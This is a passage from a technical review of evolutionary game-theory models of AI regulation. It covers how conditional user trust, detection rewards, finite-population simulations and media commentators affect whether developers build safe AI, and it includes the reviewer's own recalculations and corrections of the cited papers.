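With c_R = 0.5 and no detection reward, the threshold is 0.5/3.5, or 1/7. Below it, regulators don't enforce because too few users would reward them, so users can't benefit from enforcement. If a few regulators start enforcing anyway, they soon stop, but the share of discerning users may shift slightly in the meantime. The populations then return to the line of resting points, though not necessarily to the same point. Song and colleagues find such lines in a simpler class of games and call them "transversely attracting".

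The detection reward is useful here, although it is irrelevant at TCC. A reward of 2 lowers the threshold from 1/7 to 1/11, because a lone enforcer finds violators everywhere. Once all developers comply, the government stops paying the reward, and discerning users keep regulators enforcing. A government that expects users to become discerning could therefore treat the reward as a temporary cost. Without such users, the enforcement cycle and the payments would continue.

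If unsafe AI is still somewhat useful (ε > 0), discerning users gain whenever a regulator enforces, so their share only rises. Once it exceeds 1/7 and at least a few regulators enforce, enforcement spreads, developers follow, and the populations reach TCC. They can also reach TCC from slightly below this threshold. For example, if 10% of each group cooperates at the start and ε = 0.5, enforcement declines at first, but the regulators that still enforce benefit discerning users enough to push their share past 1/7.

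For harmful AI, the trap is much harder to escape than this threshold implies. From the same starting point with ε = −0.5, all three shares fall, and the populations end up with no enforcement, no compliance and fewer than 10% of users discerning. Starting above 1/7 may only delay this outcome. Enforcement then grows for a while, but users who adopt under a diligent regulator still mostly get unsafe systems, which harm them. Many start refusing AI before developers have had time to change.

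In the most favourable case, every regulator enforces from the start. Even then, with 10% of developers complying and ε = −0.5, the populations reach TCC only if more than about 88% of users are discerning. With 20% complying, the threshold is about 64%. For dangerous technology, early compliance by developers therefore matters at least as much as the public's attitude to regulators. A government could require some safety work before a product goes on sale, instead of relying on penalties after people have used it.

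### Adding users who trust blindly

The model leaves out an obvious type of user, one who adopts whatever is on sale. Users can only trust conditionally or refuse. Alalawi and colleagues study unconditional trust in the basic model and conditional trust in this one, so the two strategies never compete. The analysis below lets them compete. It is calculated from the published payoffs and is not a result of the paper.

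Let d be the share of discerning users and a the share who adopt blindly, with the rest refusing. An enforcing regulator earns b_R from both kinds of adopter, while an idle one earns it only from the blind. A regulator's gain from enforcing becomes

−c_R + b_R d + (b_fo − v)(d + a)(1 − y)

When all users adopt and all developers comply, the last term is zero, so enforcement holds only if d is greater than c_R/b_R. With c_R = 0.5 and b_R = 4, d must be greater than 1/8.

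This is encouraging in that seven out of eight users can be careless without undermining enforcement. The careless users also benefit from the discerning minority, whose potential refusal keeps regulators enforcing. But the minimum share of discerning users is sensitive to b_R and c_R. Alalawi and colleagues also run their conditional-trust model with b_R = 1, and at that income half of all users would need to be discerning. With c_R = 5 and b_R = 4, enforcement would not be sustained even if every user were discerning.

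A share of discerning users below the minimum can still help if regulators also receive a detection reward. Suppose 1/16 of users are always discerning and the rest always adopt blindly. The discerning users reduce the effective cost of enforcement from 0.5 to 0.25. With a net detection reward of 1.5, the enforcement cycle continues, but the average share of unsafe developers falls from one third to one sixth. Without the reward, enforcement collapses even with these users, as in the basic model.

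A more serious problem is whether users stay discerning. A blind user does better than a discerning one by

(1 − z)b_U(y + ε(1 − y))

If every regulator enforces, discerning users have no advantage over blind users. Both adopt the same systems and get the same benefit, so nothing in the model maintains the share of discerning users. If some regulators are idle while most systems are safe, blind users do better, because they adopt safe systems that discerning users turn down. Users therefore start to abandon conditional trust just when it is needed to push idle regulators to enforce.

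Suppose that all developers comply, half of users are discerning and half are blind. One regulator in ten then stops enforcing, perhaps after a budget cut. Regulators that don't enforce lose half of their income, so enforcement recovers, but by then some discerning users have copied the blind ones, and the share of discerning users has fallen from 50% to about 42%. A second lapse of the same size reduces that share to 32%. A third reduces it to 13%, barely above the minimum of 12.5%, and enforcement collapses after a fourth.

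An observer who tracked only enforcement and compliance would see each of the first three recoveries as a success, because both return to 100%. The warning sign is the falling number of users who would leave if the regulator stopped enforcing. This number is hard to measure because discerning and blind users behave identically while regulators are enforcing.

The outcome after a collapse depends on ε. When unsafe AI is still useful (ε above zero), blind users still do better than discerning ones, and the populations can settle in a state where everyone adopts unsafe systems. A lone discerning user in that state would refuse every system and get nothing. When ε is −0.5 and fewer than a third of developers comply, discerning users do better than blind ones because they adopt less often and suffer less harm. Conditional trust therefore has some chance of recovering, although users who always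 refuse do better still. Discernment is thus more likely to survive for technology that does damage when regulation fails than for technology that only becomes less useful.

The published conditional-trust model avoids this erosion only because its users cannot choose to trust blindly. Its conclusion that discerning users are "essential to enable a stable and long-lasting trust" holds for regulators' incentives, since some users must be willing to leave, but it does not show that users would remain discerning. Bashir and colleagues include users who always adopt, and conclude that blind trust cannot prevent a drift towards unsafe AI. If checking lowered users' payoffs at all, the problem would be worse, because discerning users would then do worse than blind ones even when every regulator enforces.

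### Where reputation comes from

The model assumes that users have free and accurate information about regulators. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), a study by largely the same group, acknowledges that the earlier work left open how users would get this information. It adds journalists and other commentators, who may misinform users.

The incentive to enforce weakens if discerning users sometimes fail to recognise an idle regulator. If they recognise it only half of the time, it keeps half of the income it would otherwise have lost from them, and the minimum share of discerning users doubles from 1/8 to 1/4. The model also assumes that users find out whether a regulator enforces before their next encounter, but a regulator's reputation may lag behind its conduct. An agency with a good record could stop enforcing and keep users' trust for years.

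Most people do not follow the work of AI regulators, but they may not need to. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that large enterprises, which serve many other users, could form reliable impressions of regulators. A hospital group that refuses products from a badly supervised market could have as much effect as thousands of individual users, if b_R depends on the volume of adoption. They also recommend registering AI models, so that users can tell which evaluation applies to which system. Evaluators could publish their experiments before running them, and later explain how they dealt with unexpected findings, to show that they were really looking for dangers.

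These proposals would reveal what regulators do, as the model requires. Publishing only the number of violations would be much less useful, because a low number could mean either that developers comply or that nobody checks, and a discerning user has to know which.

### Why income has to depend on adoption

The other crucial assumption is that a regulator loses money when users refuse AI. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, another study from the same network, suggest two ways this might happen. Taxes on sales of AI products could fund regulators, or governments could spend more on regulation as adoption grows.

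Neither is sufficient as described. If the government pools the tax revenue and divides it equally among regulators, those that enforce receive the same amount as those that don't. The income b_R then cancels, as in the basic model, and enforcement collapses even if every user is discerning. The money would have to go to the regulator that supervised the product. An auditor that charges a fee for each product sold under its certificate meets this requirement. A national regulator might also meet it if regulators abroad imitate whichever regulators are best funded.

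Only the part of a regulator's income that depends on adoption gives it a financial reason to enforce. Suppose an agency has a budget worth 4 per encounter, of which a tenth varies with adoption. If it stopped enforcing, it would lose 0.4 but save 0.5 on enforcement, so it would stop. A public agency would therefore need a deterrent other than lost revenue, such as dismissal of its leaders or public embarrassment. In the equations, any loss greater than c_R that reliably follows from not enforcing would have the same effect at TCC as lost revenue.

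The condition depends on c_R as well as b_R, so governments can also reduce the cost. Alalawi and colleagues recommend that governments build their own capacity to assess large AI systems and subsidise organisations that make regulation more effective. In the model, reducing c_R is the more dependable measure because it helps everywhere. Halving it from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the threshold of the low-trust trap from 1/7 to 1/14 and the minimum share of discerning users from 1/8 to 1/16. A lower c_R also leaves more room for errors in regulators' reputations.

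The model assigns regulators to developers at random, and Alalawi and colleagues list the lack of partner choice as a limitation. Choice could give discerning users more power. In Clark and Hadfield's regulatory markets, for example, these users could make developers prefer a strict regulator to a lenient one. Suppose the payoffs are those above and nobody refuses AI altogether. A developer that complies under a strict regulator sells to every user and earns 3.5, while one that cuts corners under an idle regulator sells only to blind users and earns 4(1 − d). Developers would therefore choose the strict regulator if more than 1/8 of users are discerning, and the idle one if fewer are.

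## Simulations of finite populations with chance and error

Alalawi and colleagues simulate groups of only 100 members each, and chance changes some of the conclusions drawn from the equations, including whether a society can escape the low-trust trap.

### From copying to long-run shares

Under the Fermi rule, an individual copies a peer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the peer's payoff minus the individual's own and the selection strength β is 0.1. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, took this formula from physics, where β corresponds to inverse temperature. At β = 0 people copy at random, and at very high β the better strategy always wins. They also showed that in large populations with small β the rule reduces to the replicator equation. The match is close at β = 0.1, where even with a payoff gap of 4 a strategy spreads only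 1.3% more slowly than a replicator equation on the same timescale predicts. The copying rule therefore does not explain why the simulations and the equations disagree where they do.

After a mutation, the number of members playing the new strategy starts at one and goes up or down by one at a time until it reaches 0 or 100. Payoffs depend only on what the other two groups are doing, so the new strategy's advantage Δ stays the same however many members copy it. A rise is always e^(βΔ) times as likely as a fall. Summing the resulting geometric series gives the fixation probability:

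ρ = (1 − e^(−βΔ)) / (1 − e^(−100βΔ))

With no advantage either way, the formula gives a probability of 1/100. An advantage of 1 raises it to 9.5%, and a disadvantage of 1 lowers it to about 1 in 210,000.

Veller and Hayward (2015), in *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, proved that when mutations are rare, the long-run behaviour of several populations approaches that of a Markov chain over the uniform states (a random process whose next state depends only on its present one). For the AI model, this replaces about a million combinations (101³) with the eight corners of the cube. From each corner the system can make three moves, one for each group. The probability of each move is the mutant's fixation probability divided by three, because Alalawi and colleagues assume that the next mutant is equally likely to come from any group. Solving the chain gives the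 stationary distribution.

### A route out of the low-trust trap

The table shows the important transitions when the system starts at NDD, in the model with conditional trust, a low enforcement cost (c_R = 0.5), no detection reward and mildly harmful unsafe AI (ε = −0.1). T again means a discerning user.

| Move | What happens | Payoff advantage | Fixation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDD → TDD | Users become discerning | 0 | 0.01 |
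| TDD → TDC | Regulators start enforcing | 3 | 0.26 |
| TDC → TCC | Developers start complying | 1 | 0.095 |
| TDC → NDC | Users go back to refusing | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| TCC → TDC | Developers stop complying | −1 | 0.000005 |

Discerning users first replace refusers through random drift alone, because the two earn the same payoff while no regulator enforces. Once all users are discerning, a regulator that enforces earns 3 more than an idle one, so enforcement spreads easily. The risk comes at TDC, where users are adopting harmful systems and may go back to refusing before developers change. Developers change first about 70% of the time.

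On average, the system takes about 500 mutants to get from NDD to TCC and about 630,000 to leave TCC, so it spends more than 99.9% of its time at TCC. With ε = −0.5, users give up faster and only about a third of attempts from TDC succeed, but the share of time at TCC is still about 99.9%.

The replicator equation cannot produce this escape, because in an infinite population a strategy with no advantage never becomes more common. The finite model is more realistic in this respect, but the escape is less reassuring than the 99.9% figure suggests, because it depends on an exact tie between the payoffs of two strategies. If finding out about regulators lowered users' payoff by 0.5, an eighth of what they gain from safe AI, the chance of the first step would fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,900. Encarnação and colleagues rely on a similar tie in their environmental model, where the government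 can drift out of universal defection because its first move does not lower its payoff.

The escape is also very slow. When a neutral strategy takes over a group of 100, it needs on average about 20,000 copying decisions, or 200 per member. If users reconsidered once a month, this step alone would last more than 16 years. The method is accurate only if the time between mutants is longer than this, and the escape needs about 500 mutants, so it would take thousands of years. More frequent experimentation would speed it up. Regulators begin to gain from enforcing once more than a seventh of users are discerning, and there is a 1 in 15 chance that the number of discerning users will drift from 1 to 15. If a regulator happened to try enforcing then, users would not need to drift all the way to 100. But this cannot happen in the chain, where only one group changes at a time.

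### Results for cheap and expensive enforcement

Alalawi and colleagues varied the detection reward (b_fo) for both signs of ε, with and without conditional trust, first at c_R = 0.5 and then at c_R = 5. The next table shows the results of applying the same chain to their payoffs for two values of ε and two rewards. These results do not come from the paper. Each entry gives the percentage of time that users adopt AI, with the percentage of time that they adopt safe AI in brackets.

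| Enforcement cost and risk | Ordinary trust, no reward | Ordinary trust, b_fo = 2 | Conditional trust, no reward | Conditional trust, b_fo = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c_R = 0.5, ε = 0.5 | 100 (1) | 100 (66) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| c_R = 0.5, ε = −0.5 | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| c_R = 5, ε = 0.5 | 100 (1) | 100 (1) | 0 (0) | 22 (11) |
| c_R = 5, ε = −0.5 | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) | 6 (3) |

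Alalawi and colleagues find that when enforcement is cheap and unsafe AI is still useful, users adopt AI regardless of what regulators do. With a small reward, regulators remain idle and the system stays at TDD. A larger reward produces a mixture of TCC, TCD and TDC, which is the finite version of the enforcement cycle. When unsafe AI is harmful, none of the rewards they tried leads to trust.

Conditional trust solves both problems at every reward level because it removes the regulator's incentive to stop enforcing. At TCC under ordinary trust, a regulator that stops enforcing saves 0.5, and its strategy has a fixation probability of 0.05. Under conditional trust, it loses 3.5, and the fixation probability is practically zero.

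Much of this reverses when enforcement is expensive. Under ordinary trust, the reward would have to exceed 5.5 for a lone regulator to gain by enforcing at TDD. Conditional trust lowers that threshold to 1.5, and above it Alalawi and colleagues find a cycle from TCC through TCD, TDD and TDC. (They label both risk levels ε < 0 when discussing this case, apparently by mistake.) Safe adoption becomes possible in this cycle but remains uncommon.

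Conditional trust hurts users most in the third row, where enforcement is expensive and unsafe AI is still useful. Under ordinary trust, everyone adopts unsafe systems and users earn 2 on average. Discerning users adopt nothing and earn nothing when there is no detection reward, and a reward of 2 raises their average only to about 0.65. They refuse because nobody is enforcing, and they would refuse a safe system just as readily. Alalawi and colleagues instead attribute the drop in adoption to regulators, who they say "restrict access to AI, deeming it unsafe", but no regulator in the model can block a product or rule on its safety.

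Whether this outcome is bad depends on who bears the harm. The model includes only the benefit to the user, so a system that helps its user but endangers bystanders has a positive ε. Lower adoption of such a system could be an improvement.

### Where the two methods disagree

The equations and the finite model disagree most when AI is harmful, there is a detection reward and trust is ordinary. With ε = −0.5, a net reward of 1.5 and half of each group cooperating at the start, Alalawi and colleagues find that the equations lead to a cycle in which all users adopt. In the finite model with the same payoffs, the system spends about 98% of its time at NDD.

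The outcomes differ because of how long the bad phases last. In the equations, a phase in which most systems are unsafe ends before the few remaining refusers can multiply, and adopters do better than refusers over the whole cycle. In the chain, the system stays at TDD until a mutant takes over. A refusing user gains 2 there and takes over with probability 0.18, while an enforcing regulator gains only 1 and takes over with probability 0.095. If enforcement takes over, the system moves to TDC, where users can again switch to refusing. Users keep trusting through both TDD and TDC only about 12% of the time.

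The two methods also give different results for penalties. In the equations, doubling the penalty u halves average enforcement and leaves compliance unchanged. In the chain, with ε = 0.5 and a detection reward of 2, doubling u raises compliance from 66% to 73% and lowers enforcement only from 50% to 45%. Regulators in the chain either all enforce or all stay idle, so they cannot settle at a lower level of enforcement. The harsher penalty instead shortens the time developers remain non-compliant at TDC. The claim that penalties do not affect compliance therefore depends on regulators being able to adjust gradually.

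The equations suit large groups in which every strategy always has a few followers, which describes AI users fairly well. The chain suits small groups that rarely experiment, which seems closer to regulators. Encarnação and colleagues simulated an intermediate case for their environmental model, with 50 members per group and a 2% mutation rate. The populations moved between corners in the order that the chain predicted, but a predicted cycle settled into a steady mixture. If the AI model behaves similarly, its long-run shares describe a society that switches between extremes more than a real one would.

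### Parameters that nobody has measured

TCC is nearly certain under conditional trust largely because the model has 100 members per group. With ten in each, the chance that a non-compliant developer takes over at TCC rises from 1 in 210,000 to 1 in 16. The share of time at TCC then falls from 99.9% to about 45% (for ε = −0.5 and no reward). Cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 has a similar effect, because the results depend mainly on β multiplied by the group size. The number of AI regulators or leading developers is arguably closer to ten than to 100. Veller and Hayward note that the rare-mutation method works best when populations are not too large. Its results are also less decisive at those sizes.

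The relative frequency of mutants also matters in a cycle. If regulators try new strategies half as often as users and developers do, the share of time at TCC in the enforcement cycle (first row, ordinary trust, b_fo = 2) rises from 33% to 44%, because regulators take longer to discover that they can stop enforcing. In a simple coordination game, by contrast, Veller and Hayward found that the long-run shares stayed the same if one population experimented more than the other.

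The eight-corner picture also requires that users' payoffs do not depend on other users. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008), a review of these methods, explains that when a mixture of strategies within one population is an equilibrium, the time to fixation can grow exponentially with population size, so in practice fixation never happens. A mixture like this could arise if the first firms to adopt an AI system gained an edge over their competitors but later adopters did not. Adopters and refusers could then coexist indefinitely, which a chain over uniform states would not capture.

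These simulations assume that agents copy one another. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* fitted the Fermi rule and two alternatives to the choices of people playing a cooperation game. Players' choices matched the previous action of their most successful neighbour about 75% of the time. This is not strong evidence of imitation, because defection was almost always the most successful action, so anyone who defected for any reason seemed to be imitating. Data on regulators would have the same problem, since an agency that cuts its inspections after a rival has done so may only be saving money.

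*Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* favors a different rule, introspection, in which players revise their own strategy without copying a peer. It argues that imitation makes less sense when a strategy that works for one player may not work for another. This applies to AI, where a hospital and a student have little reason to copy each other's adoption decisions. Introspection also undermines the reduction to eight corners, which requires an unused strategy to stay unused until a mutant tries it.

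The most important unmeasured quantity is the regulator's cost of enforcing relative to the income it would lose by not enforcing. Alalawi and colleagues simulate costs of 0.5 and 5, one below and one above an income of 4, so the two cases were bound to give opposite results. A government cannot learn from these simulations whether its own regulators' costs are above or below the income they would lose.

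## Models in which journalists and commentators inform users

Conditional trust depends on users knowing which regulators enforce the rules. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that a later model could add academics and commentators as another population, since they could tell users this. Balabanova and colleagues built that model in a 2025 preprint, which *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* published online in April 2026. The commentators in this model are journalists and other opinion leaders. Like regulators, they have their own interests and may prefer to skip the work.

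### What a commentator gains by investigating

Each encounter now involves a commentator as well as a user, a developer and a regulator. The commentator can investigate at a cost of c_I, in which case its recommendation is always correct. If it doesn't investigate, it avoids this cost, but its recommendation is wrong with probability p_w. If the user follows the recommendation, the commentator gains a reputational benefit b_I when it is right and loses c_w when it is wrong. Users either follow recommendations or never adopt AI.

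The paper defines p_w inconsistently. In its parameter list and payoff tables, p_w is the probability that a careless recommendation is wrong, but in one passage of the text it is the probability that the recommendation is right. The definition in the payoff tables is more reliable because the equations come from those tables. The inconsistency doesn't affect the simulations, which set p_w to 0.5, so a careless recommendation is equally likely to be right or wrong.

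If x is the share of users who follow recommendations, a commentator's gain from investigating is

x p_w(b_I + c_w) − c_I

Investigating prevents an error with probability p_w, and each prevented error is worth b_I + c_w to the commentator, who earns the benefit b_I and avoids the loss c_w. When every user follows recommendations, investigating is worthwhile if b_I is greater than c_I/p_w − c_w.

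With p_w = 0.5 and c_w = 1, investigating at a cost of 0.5 is worthwhile for any positive b_I. A cost of 5 requires b_I to exceed 9, more than twice what a user gains from a safe AI system. Balabanova and colleagues consider the higher cost less realistic. A good reason to agree is that the commentator in the model bears the cost at every encounter, whereas a newspaper investigates once and then informs all its readers. The cost per reader could be tiny for a national paper but prohibitive for a small trade newsletter.

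### Reporting on developers or on regulators

The paper's model has two versions, which differ in what commentators investigate. In the first they investigate developers, so a user who follows a diligent commentator adopts safe systems and refuses unsafe ones. An unsafe developer, which would otherwise sell as well as a safe one, therefore sells nothing, while a safe developer earns b_P − c_P, or 3.5 with the usual numbers.

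Regulators have no role in this version's safe state. Nobody adopts an unsafe system, so there is nobody to punish, and a regulator that enforced would only lose c_R. Safe development is stable without enforcement. (The paper's text attaches the stability conditions to a state with unsafe developers and enforcing regulators, but its eigenvalue table shows that this is a misprint.)

In the second version, commentators investigate regulators, and users adopt AI only if the commentator reports that the regulator is enforcing the rules. When commentators are diligent, this is the same as conditional trust with perfect information. The table compares the conditions under which each version's safe state is stable.

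| Condition | Commentators investigate developers | Commentators investigate regulators |
|---|---|---|
| For commentators to investigate | p_w(b_I + c_w) > c_I | p_w(b_I + c_w) > c_I |
| For developers to comply | b_P > c_P | u > c_P |
| For regulators to enforce | they stay idle | b_R > c_R |

The first version's conditions are easier to meet. They require b_P to exceed c_P, which a developer would need anyway to sell a safe product at a profit, and they don't depend on the cost of enforcement. When Balabanova and colleagues solved the equations numerically, the two versions behaved similarly except in some runs with expensive enforcement (c_R = 5).

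The comparison uses the same investigation cost, c_I, for both versions, but in practice reporting on developers costs more. Testing an advanced AI system is expensive, whereas finding out whether an agency inspects anyone may require little more than its budget and inspection records. If investigating developers costs 5 and investigating regulators costs 0.5, a reputational benefit of 1 is enough to sustain reporting on regulators but not on developers.

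In their finite-population simulations, with c_I = 5 and ε = 0.2, accurate reporting collapses and unsafe development spreads when commentators gain little from being right and lose little from being wrong. Larger reputational stakes restore accurate reporting and safe development. Language models playing the commentators also investigate more when b_I is high. Users keep following recommendations even after accurate reporting collapses, because at ε = 0.2 an unsafe system is still slightly useful. Their average payoff is 0.4 when every developer is unsafe and commentators are guessing, compared with 4 in the safe state.

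If unsafe AI is harmful, the low-trust trap returns and is harder to escape than before. Suppose ε = −0.5, c_I = 0.5, p_w = 0.5, and nobody investigates, follows recommendations, complies or enforces. A lone investigator has no audience and loses 0.5. A lone follower acts on guesses and loses 1 on average. Users can therefore no longer drift out of the trap without loss, and every other first step lowers somebody's payoff by at least 0.5.

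### When careless commentary is enough

Commentators who do not investigate can still sustain safe AI if they are right often enough. The paper's list of stable states omits this case, but it follows from the eigenvalue table.

Take the version in which commentators report on regulators, and suppose that all of them are careless. They recommend an enforcing regulator's market with probability 1 − p_w and an idle regulator's with probability p_w. A regulator therefore keeps enforcing if

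b_R(1 − 2p_w) > c_R

An unsafe developer pays the penalty only when somebody adopts its system, so developers keep complying if

u(1 − p_w) > c_P

With b_R = 4, c_R = 0.5, u = 1.5 and c_P = 0.5, p_w must be below about 0.44 for regulators and below 0.67 for developers, so commentators who are wrong 40% of the time would be accurate enough. When commentators report on developers instead, the condition is b_P(1 − 2p_w) > c_P, which again requires p_w to be below about 0.44.

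Careless commentary leaves users worse off even when it works. At p_w = 0.2, they reject one in five safe systems, and their average payoff is 3.2 instead of 4. With b_I = c_w = 1 and c_I = 0.5, commentators have no incentive to investigate, because doing so would gain them 0.4 and cost 0.5.

Balabanova and colleagues set p_w at 0.5 in their simulations, the one value at which careless recommendations carry no information, so their results understate what mediocre journalism can achieve. Even at 0.5, not every commentator has to investigate. Regulators and developers are affected by how often users receive wrong information on average, and that error rate falls to the 0.44 threshold if one commentator in eight investigates and the rest guess.

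### Media without a regulator

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) removes the regulator from the model. The same eighteen researchers wrote both media papers, so the second is not independent support for the first.

In this model, each user follows one of four strategies: always adopt, never adopt, follow a good media outlet, or follow a bad one. The good outlet charges a fee and identifies a developer's behaviour correctly with probability q. The bad outlet is free and guesses. Both outlets' behaviour is fixed, so the model leaves out journalists' incentives and can show only whether users and developers would respond to good information.

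A safe system is worth 0.4 to the user and an unsafe one −0.8 (ε = −2). A sale is worth 0.4 to the developer. Except where Correia da Fonseca and colleagues vary them, q is 0.9 and the fee and the cost of safe development are both 0.1.

Only readers of the good outlet give developers a reason to comply, because everyone else treats safe and unsafe products alike. If g is the share of users who read it, a developer's gain from complying is

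b_P(2q − 1)g − c_P

With the standard values, compliance spreads when more than 31% of users read the good outlet.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues report that cooperation breaks down when safe development costs more than about 0.25 or the fee exceeds about 0.35. The higher either cost is, the more accurate the outlet has to be. They found similar patterns with the replicator equation and with simulations of 100 users and 50 developers.

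The limit on the fee looks too high. The payoffs imply that reading the good outlet can be a user's best choice, at some share of safe developers, only if the fee is below 0.267(2q − 1), which is 0.21 at q = 0.9. A fee of 0.1 requires the outlet to be right at least 69% of the time, and a fee of 0.2 requires 87.5%. At q = 0.9 and a fee above 0.21, some mixture of always adopting and never adopting beats reading the outlet whatever the share of safe developers, and the standard replicator equation eventually eliminates any strategy that is beaten in this way. The equations as printed multiply each growth rate by an extra factor, one minus the strategy's share, which may account for some of the difference. Mutation, which keeps reintroducing readers, may explain why the simulations also show cooperation at higher fees.

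Their measure of cooperation also needs careful interpretation. It averages the share of safe developers with the user adoption rate, so a user raises the score even by adopting a harmful system.

Universal safe adoption never lasts in this model. Once nearly all developers are safe, users who adopt everything without reading do better than readers because they avoid the fee. Blind adoption then spreads, unsafe developers exploit it, and the good outlet becomes worth paying for again. Blind users would also erode safe adoption under conditional trust, but the fee speeds this up.

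If the cycle follows the standard replicator equation, its averages can be calculated in the same way as those of the enforcement cycle. With the standard values, on average 82% of developers are safe and 31% of users read the good outlet. Halving the fee raises the average share of safe developers to 88%. Halving the cost of safe development doesn't change the share of safe developers but halves the readership, as in the inspection game.

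Whether the cycle continues also depends on the starting mix of strategies. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting combinations, and 38.6% of them ended with no adoption and no safe development. In one pair of runs, the population kept cycling when half of its developers were safe at the start, but collapsed when 45% were. Their simulations of finite populations escape from complete collapse because random experimentation keeps producing a few readers and safe developers.

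### Whether journalists would keep investigating

Balabanova and colleagues conclude that media can act as "soft" regulation where institutional regulation is missing. Their model supports this largely because it assumes that careless commentators are wrong with probability p_w regardless of how many developers are safe, so commentators' incentive to investigate never weakens.

A lazy commentator could do better than guess. Suppose it recommends every product without looking. It is then wrong only when the developer is unsafe, and with all users following recommendations, the gain from investigating becomes

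(1 − y)(b_I + c_w) − c_I

where y is again the share of developers who comply. When everyone complies, this is −c_I, and no reputational reward can make investigating worthwhile. This calculation is not in the paper, but the problem is the one that defeats detection rewards for regulators. Commentators don't even need to work out that praise is safe, since they can copy colleagues who praise everything and are never caught out. With b_I = c_w = 1 and c_I = 0.5, the result is a cycle in which a quarter of developers are unsafe on average. That is still much better than having no journalists at all, but it is not the stable safety of the published model.

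Commentators can also be rewarded for being right only if somebody finds out who was right. If the truth emerges in only a quarter of cases, and commentators gain or lose reputation only then, the b_I needed at c_I = 0.5 rises from zero to 3. Readers must judge the remaining reports some other way. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) shows that even rational readers who are unsure of an outlet's quality will think better of it when its reports match what they already believe. Outlets then slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs, which can leave everyone worse off. The slant is smaller when readers get independent evidence of the truth. Chatbot users often get such evidence within minutes, but they may never learn whether the developer skipped a security test.

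Economists disagree about whether competition reduces media bias. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, competition between independently owned outlets can reduce it. Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer assume that readers also want to see their beliefs confirmed, and conclude that competition "does not reduce, and may even exaggerate, media bias", according to Harvard Magazine's *The Market for News*.

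An outlet's bias may matter less to developers than to users. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues propose a future model in which an outlet starts out trusting or distrusting every developer and corrects itself only if its investigation uncovers the truth. If it does so with probability d, then under the payoffs of the four-population model and without enforcement, a developer gains b_P d − c_P from complying, whichever bias the outlet has. A trusting outlet recommends too many unsafe products and a distrusting one rejects too many safe ones, but both reward safety to the extent that they investigate. Outlets therefore need to be able to afford investigations, and AI may be making that harder. According to a background report by the Forum on Information and Democracy (2026), generative AI adds to the economic pressure on independent media and erodes trust in information.

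Correia da Fonseca and colleagues cite three real cases in which publicity changed what firms did. Google improved its search feature after it was widely ridiculed for suggesting putting glue on pizza. Apple let users choose whether to have their Siri recordings reviewed after *The Guardian* reported that contractors were listening to them. OpenAI dropped non-disparagement clauses for departing staff after an investigation by Vox. These successes were picked to illustrate the idea, so they are weak evidence of how often publicity works. A hidden flaw in an AI model would also be much harder to prove than the faults in these cases, which a screenshot, a source or a leaked document could establish.

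Balabanova and colleagues therefore recommend making developers and regulators more transparent, which would lower c_I. With p_w = 0.5 and c_w = 1, halving c_I from 5 to 2.5 would reduce the required b_I from 9 to 4. But developers with something to hide are unlikely to open their records voluntarily, so journalists would probably need an enforced disclosure law.

Publicity works in both models by making users refuse a product that would hurt them. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out wider harms, such as biased decisions against minorities, and say that government enforcement is needed to ensure safety in all circumstances. If an AI system serves its users well but injures other people, an accurate report may not reduce its sales.

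## Repeated-use models: when users stop checking

Users can check an AI system themselves instead of relying on journalists. Someone who uses the same system every day can check it often, but each check takes time, and a good record makes the next one seem less necessary. Bashir and colleagues model this situation, representing trust as less frequent checking and regulation as a fixed penalty.

### Trust as a way to save effort

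The idea goes back to *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, in which Han, Perret and Powers studied pairs of players who meet about 50 times. In each round, both gain 1 if they cooperate. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the defector gains 2. Each check on what the partner did lowers a player's payoff by 0.25. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, so it has to check every round. A trusting player checks every round only until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three. It then checks a quarter of the time, unless it catches a defection.

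The model also included a player designed to exploit this behaviour, which cooperates until its partner trusts it and then always defects. Trusting was still the most common strategy when a check cost less than about 0.3. At high costs, players who always defect took over, though players cooperated more than in a population without trust-based strategies.

The best rate of checking depends on how much effort a check takes. If checks take no effort, a trusting player should check every time. Otherwise an intermediate rate works best, because frequent checks waste effort and rare ones give exploiters more time. When checks took little effort but trusting players seldom made them, adding trust-based strategies reduced cooperation.

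Perret and colleagues extended the model to games in which cheating is less tempting. In a stag hunt, where the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate, players who check are useful mainly at the start. Once cooperation is common, they are replaced by players who always cooperate and spend no effort on checking. This does no harm, because nobody gains by exploiting unconditional cooperators. In a prisoner's dilemma, where a player gains by cheating a cooperator, cooperation depends on players who keep checking. AI users can face either game, depending on whether the penalty removes a developer's gain from cutting corners.

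Occasional checking also copes better with mistakes. Two tit-for-tat players can spend many rounds retaliating after a single accidental defection, whereas a trusting player misses most accidents because it rarely checks. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust-based strategies raised cooperation most when players made errors 2–3% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that people behave like the trusting player. In *Trust, but verify?*, Goeschl and Jarke (2014) had 152 students play a twelve-round investment game in fixed pairs. In one version, investors could pay 5 tokens, a third of their gain from a trustworthy partner, to see what the partner had done with their money. They checked 46.9% of the times they trusted, mostly in the early rounds, and they trusted no less often than investors who saw everything automatically. When checks were free, investors checked every time. A trusting player with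 the settings above would check about 44% of the time over twelve rounds, close to the rate for paid checks. But only 30 pairs had to pay for checks, and nobody fitted those settings to human behaviour.

### Five ways to use an AI system

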